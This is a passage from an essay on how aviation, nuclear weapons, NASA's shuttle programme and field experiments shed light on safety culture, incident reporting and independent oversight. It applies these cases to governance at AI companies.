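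In 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to abolish the waiver of penalties. He said that over two years it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while the agency had completed 324, and that one airline had told its pilots to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. He added that the FAA already knew about most of the problems. Pilots, controllers and a House subcommittee opposed him. The subcommittee's chairman found that in about 28% of the blocked cases the FAA had failed to ask NASA in time whether a report existed. The narrower waiver was the compromise. Reynard believes that the original waiver would eventually have ended the programme, so Bond's challenge may have helped the programme to last.

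The waiver resembles what Publius wanted from constitutional offices because it gives people a personal motive to do what safety requires. Conscientious pilots would report without it, but it also gives frightened pilots a reason to report. By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). But it depends on other people to act on them, because NASA cannot force anyone to respond. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in little over three years. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

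### Teaching junior officers to challenge the captain

Some warnings went unheeded even within the cockpit. On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s were waiting to leave a foggy airport on Tenerife. The captain of the KLM aircraft was one of the Dutch airline's most senior instructors, and his crew were close to a legal limit on working hours that could have stranded them overnight. When he first moved to take off, his first officer pointed out that they had no clearance, and he stopped. About half a minute later he started down the runway, still without permission to take off. The flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft, a Pan American jet, was clear of the runway. The captain answered emphatically that it was, and neither colleague pressed him. The two aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

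In December 1978 the captain of United Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while he dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other two crew members in the cockpit mentioned the falling fuel level several times but did not persuade him to land in time. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten of the 189 people on board. The NTSB blamed the captain for not responding to his crew, and the crew for either not understanding how urgent the problem was or failing to communicate it to him.

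Few people could have a stronger commitment to safety than these crews, whose own lives were at stake. The junior officers had the relevant facts or the right question, but they had no accepted way to insist, and a captain could treat insistence as insubordination.

In 1979 the NTSB recommended that airlines train captains in participative management and other crew members in assertiveness. NASA held a workshop on the subject that year, which John Lauber, who co-wrote the first ASRS report, helped organise. United began its course in 1981, and the method became known as crew resource management (CRM). Captains learned to ask for objections before acting. Junior officers learned to raise a concern by getting the captain's attention, saying what was wrong, proposing a remedy and then asking for agreement. Whole crews practised in simulators and then watched themselves on video. Since 1998 the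 FAA has required the major airlines to give this training. The captain still has the final say, but a first officer who speaks up is now following company procedure. Airlines also renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring", so that the job title included the duty to check the other pilot.

Some pilots mocked the early courses as charm school. Robert Helmreich, a psychologist who studied airline crews, found that most pilots' attitudes improved, but a minority rejected the training and the gains faded without refresher courses. In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published evaluations. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and behaved better in simulators, but the reviewers could not establish an effect on accidents. A 2008 meta-analysis of 16 studies by Paul O'Connor and colleagues found large effects on attitudes and behaviour. It also found too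 little data on accidents.

The best-known success came in July 1989, when a United DC-10 lost all its hydraulic controls over Iowa. The crew and an off-duty instructor worked out how to steer with the engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. The captain, Al Haynes, credited crew training. One flight proves little, but Haynes invited help, whereas the Tenerife captain had dismissed it.

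CRM changed how ordinary pilots behaved because an investigator had identified the problem, employers taught a procedure and a regulator made the training compulsory. Professional dedication had not produced the same change in their predecessors, and the airlines did not achieve it by hiring braver first officers. A defender of commitment could still claim CRM as a change in character, since it altered habits and not the organisation chart.

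### How much safer, and why

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of the US government and the industry, calculated that the risk of death on American airlines fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. After a crash near Buffalo in February 2009, no US passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person until the collision of January 2025. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968 to 1977, and one for every 2.7 million in 1998 to 2007.

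Much of this must be due to better technology. Jet engines became more reliable, and navigation and weather forecasting improved. In the same month as the TWA crash, the FAA ordered airlines to fit an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Later equipment warned them of other aircraft. These devices made flying safer even for pilots who would never have filed a report or attended a course.

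The effects of equipment and institutions are hard to separate, however, because investigators and people who filed safety reports helped identify what equipment was needed. NASA traces the collision-avoidance system partly to ASRS and calls ASRS reports "key" to the development of CRM, though NASA runs ASRS and so has an interest in crediting it. Airlines in poorer countries have flown the same aircraft models with far higher death rates, which suggests that regulation and training matter too, but those countries also tend to have worse radar, runways and weather information.

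The most useful evidence comes from Susan Baker, an injury researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues, who examined the types of error in 558 airline mishaps from 1983 to 2002. The rate of mishaps involving pilot error fell by 40%, and the rate of those involving poor crew interaction fell by 68%, while the overall rate barely changed. One would expect this pattern if CRM worked, since better engines alone would not improve crew communication. Better cockpit displays and warnings could still explain part of it by giving crews less to disagree about. There is no comparable estimate for ASRS. Reynard thinks it reasonable to say that the system has saved lives, but admits that nobody can document accidents that did not happen.

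### What carries over to AI

The aviation reforms relied on a steady supply of small failures that resembled the big ones. United's near miss and TWA's crash happened on the same approach for the same reason. AI companies also see small failures every day, but they know much less about which would lead to disaster if repeated on a larger scale. A reporting system can still collect these failures, but its analysts will find it harder to decide which deserve an alert.

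Aircraft also change slowly. An airline may fly the same model for thirty years, so a lesson about its cockpit stays useful for a long time. By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. It expects a company's governance and safety culture to change more slowly, so lessons about these should last longer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rejects the idea that AI is too novel for established safety science. It points to hazards that technology companies share with older industries, including permanent rush, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news". The argument is persuasive about how companies handle warnings, which went wrong before TWA 514, but it doesn't help anyone decide which odd behaviour in a model is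 a warning.

Airlines share an interest in public confidence, because a crash at one can frighten passengers away from all of them. Unlike the nuclear utilities, they also competed directly for most of this period, after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978. They still shared safety information, so competition does not rule out sharing it. But Eisenbraun records that aviation organisations agreed to support ASRS only after the FAA had removed the names of airlines and aircraft models from the database. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, so a description of an incident might identify the company even without its name.

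Pilots and controllers had strong associations to bargain for them. They also held licences that the regulator could take away, so its promise not to punish them mattered. AI researchers need no licence, and by speaking up they usually risk losing their job or shares, or being sued by their employer. A regulator's promise would do little to protect them, so proposals for AI incident reporting need to protect them from the company. An in-house scheme would not do this. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that companies which run their own schemes may be tempted to suppress reports that embarrass them or help a competitor.

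## Organisation theory, 1984 to 2003: can a well-run organisation prevent accidents?

American airlines and nuclear plants became much safer after the 1970s, but from the mid-1980s sociologists and political scientists disagreed about how far good management could prevent accidents. Some argued that it can keep a dangerous technology safe indefinitely, and others that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. If the second group is right, neither ethical commitment nor structural reform can make those technologies as safe as its supporters hope.

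### Normal accidents

The leading pessimist was the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had judged accidents like Three Mile Island inevitable. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that engineers cannot make certain systems safe by adding more warnings and safeguards. Any part of a system can fail, including the design, the procedures and the operators. Designers prepare for the failures they can foresee, but sometimes two or more small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw. Perrow called the result a normal accident, or system accident. It may be rare, but it is normal in that it follows from the nature of the system.

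Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. Perrow illustrates both in a later encyclopaedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways people cannot easily predict or observe. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage is complex, because a fault late in the process can upset the beginning. An assembly line is simpler, or "linear", because a breakdown in the middle has obvious effects. The second is tight coupling, meaning that the system has little slack. The process cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order and there are few substitutes, so a failure spreads before anyone can contain it.

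A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so a failure in one part quickly spreads to others, but the cause is easy to see. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected system accidents in them.

Perrow also thought that such systems need both central control and local discretion, and he doubted that one organisation could provide both. Control has to be central because events in a tightly coupled system move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. Operators need discretion because, in a complex system, only those closest to a strange combination of faults can make sense of it. He concluded that society should abandon the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe,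 scale them back, or redesign them to be simpler and slower to spread a failure.

Perrow wrote that "just trying harder" would not be enough to prevent catastrophes, which counts against relying on ethical commitment. He also argued that safeguards add complexity and so can create new kinds of accident, which counts against many structural reforms. One of his examples is Chernobyl, where the staff were testing a safety measure.

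But the theory applies to fewer disasters than its fame suggests. Perrow himself did not count Chernobyl, Challenger, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill or the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India as system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in all four. He thought that most accidents start with the failure of a single component and that organisations could prevent these. When they failed to, he often blamed production pressure. So even if Perrow is right about system accidents, which are rare, commitment and structure can still do a great deal to prevent the more common kind.

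His claim about the rare kind of accident is also hard to test. An accident that is inevitable but rare could happen next year or in a century, so forty years without one at a plant do not refute the claim.

### High-reliability organisations

At about the same time, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to have fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. They chose the Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the FAA's air traffic control centres, and the power operations of Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility. The researchers went to sea, watched shifts, interviewed staff at all levels and handed out questionnaires.

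Carriers were the most surprising case. Crews averaging about 20 years old launched and landed aircraft on a short, crowded deck, and many of the sailors left each year. The researchers found that the ship ran by rank and written procedure in quiet periods, but that during busy flying people deferred to whoever knew most about the immediate problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing if he saw a hazard. On one carrier, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day the seaman's superiors commended him at a formal ceremony.

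This partly answers Perrow's dilemma, since a carrier seemed able to switch between central and local control. It also combined formal structure with a commitment to safety, which the dispute over safety usually separates. The right to stop a landing was a rule, but sailors would have been too afraid to use it if officers had punished the last person who did.

*High reliability organizations*, an essay on this research, quotes a summary of the researchers' central belief, that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". It lists the features the researchers thought these organisations shared. Some depend on people, such as leaders who put safety first and recruits who fit a safety-minded culture. Others are arrangements, such as duplicate channels of communication, constant training and authority for those closest to a danger. Karl Weick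 and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned the research into *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), which advises managers to look for weak signs of trouble, distrust simple explanations, stay close to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises and defer to expertise. As the essay points out, they say little about giving a safety executive power outside the production hierarchy, so their advice is mainly about how people should think.

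The usual objection is that the Berkeley group studied successful organisations. Even if every reliable organisation in a sample has strong leaders and duplicate channels, unreliable ones may have them too. The shuttle programme shows how serious this problem is. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, NASA officials told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. Before that accident, the programme had flown 87 missions in a row without losing a crew. A researcher relying on interviews in 2002 might well have counted it as a high-reliability organisation.

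People who study accidents have the reverse problem. Perrow noted that when investigators find two suspicious conditions at a wrecked plant, they blame them, and nobody checks how many other plants have both conditions and run safely.

La Porte and his colleagues replied that they had never claimed to know what is sufficient for safety, and had only described how some organisations managed a difficult job. That is fair, but it makes the research less useful to anyone deciding what to change. Their organisations also had advantages that a company may lack. A peacetime carrier can suspend flying, and controllers can keep aircraft on the ground when the airspace is too crowded. Perrow thought that separation rules and fixed routes had made air traffic control less tightly coupled. None of the three organisations would have lost its customers to a rival by slowing down briefly.

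### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories by using formerly classified archives to examine how safely the United States had handled its nuclear weapons. This was a favourable case for the optimists because political leaders gave the highest priority to preventing an accidental war, the armed forces had plenty of money for duplicate equipment, and the people in charge of the weapons lived under military discipline. No weapon had ever accidentally caused a nuclear explosion.

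Sagan nevertheless found many close calls. On an October night in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm was linked to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin a wiring fault triggered the signal to take off instead. Pilots there ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

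Another case involved a safeguard against this sort of misunderstanding. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber circling near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if contact with the radar failed, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed both the radar and the aircraft meant to report on it, which would have looked to commanders in the United States like the start of an attack.

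In the conference paper *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons why such organisations cannot be fully safe. Duplicate safety devices often create hidden ways to fail together, tight coupling spreads a failure quickly, and members' own interests limit what they learn from accidents. He didn't think the officers were incompetent. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he concludes that the problems "reflect the inherent limits of organizational safety", and that the armed forces had still done better than anyone should reasonably have expected.

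Sagan sided with Perrow, but the evidence can be read another way. High-reliability theorists would predict decades without an accidental nuclear explosion, and a near miss can be read as a safeguard that worked or as luck. His most convincing point is that lessons often went unlearned, because high-reliability research puts so much weight on learning from mistakes. The Volk Field incident also gives some support to defenders of ethical commitment, since the alarm system caused the danger and one officer's quick thinking ended it, although it would be unwise to rely on someone intervening in time.

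### When safeguards fail together

Engineers often add a second safeguard because the chance that both will fail should be tiny. If two alarms each fail one time in a hundred, independently of each other, both will fail one time in ten thousand. If they also share a power supply that fails one time in a thousand, both will fail about eleven times as often, and a third alarm on the same supply would hardly help. This is called a common-cause failure, and in organisations a shared superior, deadline or source of information can cause one.

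After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan argued that extra guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons. An extra guard might be an insider who helps thieves get past the others. Guards may take less care because they expect colleagues to notice an intruder. Managers who feel well protected may take greater risks elsewhere. All three problems could also arise at an AI company that adds a review board and an auditor to check its safety team's work.

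Sagan was warning readers to check for these effects, not arguing against guards. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, pointed to some evidence of harmful side effects at American nuclear plants after 2001, but noted that extra guards might still bring a substantial benefit, as Sagan accepted. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation shows that an effect is possible under its assumptions, but not how large it is at a real plant.

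An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared pressure can matter in a company. Suppose that safety and production conflict 20 times a year, and that the leaders wrongly choose production in 5% of these conflicts. Their chance of getting through a year without an error is 0.95^20, or 36%. If an independent check catches 80% of their errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 1% per conflict, and the chance of a year without one rises to 82%.

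If the reviewers work to the leaders' deadline or depend on them for information, they may never see some of the errors. Suppose they miss half of them this way. They still catch 80% of the errors they see, but that is only 40% of the total. The error rate is then 3% per conflict, and the chance of a clean year drops to 54%. The table also includes a company whose leaders err in 20% of conflicts.

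| Leaders' error rate | No check | Check catches 80% of errors | Same check, with half the errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 82% | 54% |
| 20% | 1% | 44% | 8% |

A good check greatly improves the odds in both companies, but the worse leaders with a full check do only slightly better than the better leaders with none. In this calculation, stronger commitment would achieve as much as the check if it reduced the leaders' own error rate from 5% to 1%. The calculation cannot show which improvement is easier to achieve.

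The example assumes that all conflicts are equally risky, all errors are equally serious, and the reviewers never make a good decision worse. It also assumes that leaders stay as careful when they know someone will check their work. Sagan's third reason suggests they may not. If the better leaders relaxed until they erred in 25% of conflicts, the full check would let through errors in 5% of conflicts, and the company would be back at 36%.

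The least realistic assumption is that an error in one conflict does not make the next error more likely. In the shuttle programme, each decision to accept a fault made it easier to accept the fault again.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven crew members. A rubber O-ring had failed to seal a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas had escaped. Engineers had known for years that gas was damaging the O-rings. When the sociologist Diane Vaughan began researching why the shuttle had kept flying, she expected to find that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules and had believed the shuttle was safe to fly.

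Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people gradually accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. According to the original design, hot gas should never have reached the O-rings. When engineers found a damaged ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they analysed it and decided the joint could tolerate the damage, especially as a second ring sat behind the first. That decision set a precedent, and later damage of the same kind seemed to confirm their analysis. When worse damage appeared, they widened the range they considered acceptable. Several flights without any damage usually followed a bad one, so the warnings never seemed to build up.

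The best warning came in January 1985, when a shuttle flew after three unusually cold nights at the launch site. Gas got past the first ring in a joint and reached the second. Engineers saw that they needed to test the rings in the cold, but the tests had low priority because the second ring was undamaged and such weather seemed unlikely to return.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, with temperatures forecast to fall below freezing, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended a delay. They did not want to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C), the temperature of a booster joint on a cold flight the year before. They discussed the recommendation with NASA managers for two and a half hours, in a telephone call that included 34 people in three places. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me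 to launch, next April?"

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had a chart that linked cold to damage, but he could not quantify the danger. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which a senior vice president told a colleague to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then voted, without the engineers, to recommend launch. When a NASA official asked whether anyone on the line had anything to add, nobody spoke. No safety staff were on the call, because nobody had thought to invite them.

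The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) describes how managers reversed the burden of proof in these discussions. Engineers normally had to prove that it was safe to fly, but that night the managers asked them to prove that it was unsafe. NASA's reviews were supposed to rest on numbers, a rule intended to keep guesswork out of engineering. The rule worked against the engineers who wanted to wait, because they had only a trend and their professional judgement.

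*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's work to AI companies and contrasts that work with the "amoral calculator" theory of disasters. In that theory, managers weigh the cost of breaking a safety rule against the profit, and break it when the profit is greater. The managers Vaughan studied did not think they were taking a serious risk, so they were not making this calculation. The structure of the organisation also hid the danger from senior people, because each level shortened the analysis before passing it up and doubts were lost along the way. Vaughan called this structural secrecy.

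Vaughan's account fits the five years before the launch better than it fits the last evening. By then several engineers saw a serious danger and said so, but people with more authority overruled them. Perrow objected on these grounds that Vaughan had used culture to explain what she should have explained by power. What happened to the dissenters supports him. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so his superior in Utah signed it. After McDonald told the presidential commission on the accident about the telephone call, the company demoted him and reversed the demotion only under pressure from Congress.

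### Columbia

That commission, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, found that NASA's safety staff had been "silent" before the accident. It recommended a new safety office, independent of the shuttle programme, with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority. The space centres kept their own safety offices, and in 1990 Congress's auditors found that these offices got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) records that NASA never changed this arrangement.

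Later budget cuts weakened what remained. The shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power over about a decade. NASA handed much of the work, including parts of safety oversight, to a contractor and cut the number of mandatory inspections by more than half. In 2002 an outside task force reported that NASA had no truly independent safety body that could stop a critical part of a mission. The task force proposed giving such a body one of three "keys" to a launch, so that nobody could launch without its consent.

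About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles since the earliest flights, although the design did not allow for it, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, another large piece had hit a booster. Managers gave that incident a lower classification than earlier ones of its kind, and twice postponed the deadline for dealing with it, the second time until after Columbia's mission. They were trying to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and a delay to one flight would have held up the next.

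Engineers in several centres noticed the strike and began to study it unprompted. They wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled the first request, which had not gone through the proper channels, and asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for pictures. But the engineers needed the pictures to find out whether the damage was serious. Without them, they had to use a computer model on a piece of foam about 400 times larger than anything it had been designed for.

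Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, said repeatedly that foam was not a danger to the flight. She was also due to manage launch preparations for the next mission, which a long inquiry would have delayed. This time safety staff attended the meetings, but they listened and agreed. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere. The shuttle broke up over Texas, and all seven astronauts died.

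The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had normalised foam strikes in the same way as O-ring damage. Vaughan advised the Board, so its conclusion is not entirely independent confirmation of her theory. But the records of how managers reclassified and postponed the foam problem do not depend on her interpretation. The Board found no written record of growing alarm about foam like the one booster engineers had left before 1986, so normalisation seems to have gone further with the foam.

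For its remedies, the Board drew on both sides of the academic debate. It thought high-reliability theory described the culture that NASA needed, and it took from Perrow the warning that extra layers of protection can create new ways to fail. It considered leaving the organisation as it was and improving policies and procedures, but doubted that this would be enough, and recommended structural change:

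- An independent technical authority would set the engineering standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and be the only body able to waive a requirement. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.
- The headquarters safety office would get direct authority over all the shuttle's safety staff, and its own budget.
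- NASA would reorganise the office that coordinated the shuttle's parts, so that it covered the whole vehicle. It had previously left out the orbiter, the part that carries the crew.

The first of these recommendations directly addresses normalisation. Under the old arrangement, the managers who needed the next launch also decided whether a damaged part was a problem. The Board's main model was the Navy's reactor programme, where the people in charge of the technical requirements aren't responsible for the schedule. That programme had also taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident since 1996, whereas NASA had not based its own training on the accident.

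The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that checks rockets for the Air Force before launch. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this check, against 14.6% for commercial launches. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the two groups differed in other ways, including their customers and possibly the maturity of their rockets.

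### Why Vaughan's account troubles both positions

Anyone who relies on ethical commitment to protect safety has to explain why it did not help at NASA. The engineers and managers knew the astronauts, and many had devoted their careers to human spaceflight. If they sincerely misjudged the danger, people with a stronger commitment but the same jobs, reports and record of safe flights would probably have misjudged it too. The Board therefore warned that retirements, resignations and transfers would not solve NASA's problems. The best defence of ethical commitment is that it includes the habit of doubting one's own success, which high-reliability researchers recommend and NASA had lost. But people who have come to see a fault as normal do not feel complacent, so someone else has to point out their complacency.

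Structural reformers have to explain why so many reviews made no difference. Before every launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, at which the responsible managers signed for their parts of the shuttle. A House committee found in 1986 that these reviews had worked as designed. Reviewers could not stop a flight over a fault that project managers had already declared acceptable. They used the same data and the same definition of an anomaly as the people they reviewed. In the terms of the worked example, the shared definition hid the error from the check, so the reviewers' approval increased confidence but provided no new information.

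A reformer can answer that NASA never tried real independence, because it ignored the most important part of the Rogers Commission's advice. This is a good answer for 1986 to 2003, but NASA's leaders had been free to ignore the advice, and Congress and the White House, which could have insisted on it, set the budgets that made savings on safety attractive. The Board therefore wrote that "leaders create culture" and must change it, alongside its demand for an independent authority. An independent check can protect an organisation from its own habits of thought, but only if somebody with power wants it enough to keep funding it when nothing has gone wrong for years.

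NASA strengthened its engineering and safety oversight after 2003, and a launch decision in 2006 was an early test of the changes. In July 2005, the first shuttle to fly after the accident had lost another large piece of foam. The foam missed the vehicle, but NASA stopped flights for a year. At the readiness review for the next mission, in June 2006, NASA's safety chief and chief engineer both voted against launching because of the remaining foam risk. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them, arguing that the crew could take refuge on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two accepted this and did not appeal, and the shuttle flew safely that July. Senior officials had objected by name, and the head of the agency heard them before the launch, but Griffin still made the decision alone while also being responsible for finishing the station.

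## Trials and field studies, 1973 to 2014: what character, rules and inspection change

Griffin's 2006 launch ended safely, but nobody can repeat it with a different administrator or with a safety chief who held a veto. Every accident history has this weakness. Some researchers have avoided it by comparing people or organisations that differ in one respect, ideally one assigned by lottery. They studied seminary students, textile mills, small factories and operating theatres, where the stakes were usually lower than at NASA but the outcomes were easier to count.

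### Hurry and the Good Samaritan

In December 1970 two psychologists asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to a nearby building and record a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned. The man was part of the experiment. An assistant had told some students they were late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. About half the students were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger after two religious men have walked past. The others were to speak on careers for seminary graduates.

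Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, reported that 16 of the 40 students offered some kind of help. The share was 63% among students with time to spare, 45% in the middle group and 10% among those who thought they were a few minutes late. Questionnaires about the students' religious motives did not predict who would help. The students were preparing for a vocation of service, so the result is awkward for anyone who relies on ethical commitment.

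The study was small, however. Going by the percentages, the late group had only ten students, one of whom helped, and the group with time to spare had only eight. An error in the randomisation had put too many students in the middle group. The questionnaires asked about styles of religious belief, which may have little to do with kindness, and seminary students may be too alike for differences in character to show.

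Darley and Batson's best-known conclusion, that thinking about the parable did not increase helping, is also their least secure. Of the students who were about to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, against 29% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Does the Good Samaritan Parable Increase Helping?* (1975), Anthony Greenwald reanalysed the data with a Bayesian method, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the evidence, and concluded that the data favoured some effect over none. With groups of about twenty, a gap of 24 percentage points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 50 points. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that moral reminders have no effect, though it is fair evidence that hurry affects helping.

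Interviews afterwards suggested that some of the late students who walked on had seen the man but had not worked out until later that he might need help. Others had realised it and arrived looking anxious. They were hurrying because the assistant was depending on them, so Darley and Batson attributed their behaviour to "conflict, rather than callousness". In a follow-up experiment in 1978, Batson and colleagues told some students that the researchers badly needed their data, and told others that it hardly mattered. Being in a hurry made students much less likely to help if they thought their data was important, but made little difference to the rest.

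Conscientious people often experience production pressure as an obligation to others. An engineer who keeps to a launch date is usually keeping a promise to colleagues, and may feel that this duty competes with safety. Appeals to conscience then have limited force, because keeping the promise is also a matter of conscience. An employer can do more by moving the deadline or by giving the decision to someone who does not have to meet it.

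### Codes of conduct

A single experiment with forty students is weak evidence about character in general. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined more than thirty years of research on unethical decisions at work and found that the person, the moral issue and the organisation all mattered. People who were more willing to manipulate others made more unethical choices, as did people who thought that right and wrong depend on the circumstances. Unethical choices were less common when people expected serious harm, and more common in organisations where everyone looked after themselves. These findings give companies some reason to consider character when they hire and promote.

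Their result on codes of conduct is the most useful one for the dispute over structure. Once they had allowed for other features of the organisation, merely having a code made no detectable difference to unethical choices, although the pooled data should have revealed even a small effect. Enforcing a code was associated with fewer unethical choices. One likely reason that having a code made no detectable difference is that almost every large employer now has one, so it hardly distinguishes a careful company from a careless one. The same may soon be true of frontier safety policies.

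Most of the underlying studies were surveys, which is their main weakness. The same employees often described both their employer and their own conduct, and people who behave well may be more likely to believe that their employer enforces its rules. The correlation therefore cannot show that stricter enforcement would change anyone's behaviour. Many studies also asked what people would do in imaginary cases. Several causes predicted actual behaviour better than they predicted stated intentions, which surprised Kish-Gephart and colleagues. They suggested that some unethical choices come from impulse rather than calculation, which fits the students who walked past before they had thought about it.

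### Who pays the auditor

Stronger evidence on structure comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court in 1996 ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as AI companies usually do with their evaluators. The court foresaw the conflict of interest and added safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But the plants still paid their auditors, and they reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile mill. At that price, auditors can't always have taken the measurements they reported.

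Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. They chose about half of the plants by lottery and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements.
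- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the engineers found 59% of plants above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look implausible.

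Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new arrangement cut such reports by about 80%. Of the 34 audit firms that took part in the second year, 15 worked under both systems at once, and these firms were much less likely to report compliance at the plants with the new rules. Because the same firms audited both groups of plants, this difference can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest auditors, which makes it unusually direct evidence for structural reform. It is a little less secure than the headline result, because the gap in accuracy was no longer statistically significant when the economists compared only readings by the same firms and adjusted for actual pollution.

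Six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement were polluting 0.21 standard deviations less on average. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share that complied with the limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. The regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial, and honest audits changed behaviour because it had the power to act on them and would do so.

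The trial's main weakness is that it introduced all four changes together, so it cannot show which of them produced the results. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but its timing was not chosen at random. The economists think the changes depend on one another. For example, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checked, and an auditor who needed to be rehired would still gain from a reputation for leniency. A company that copied only the central fund might therefore benefit little. The trial also lasted only two years, so auditors and plants had little time to learn how to evade the new rules.

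*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second experiment that the same economists ran in Gujarat at the same time. The regulator roughly doubled its inspections at a random set of plants, but their average pollution did not fall significantly. Inspectors had already been using their judgement to visit the worst polluters, and the extra visits went mostly to plants they had less reason to suspect. In these experiments, adding ordinary inspections achieved less than making auditors independent.

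### Random inspections

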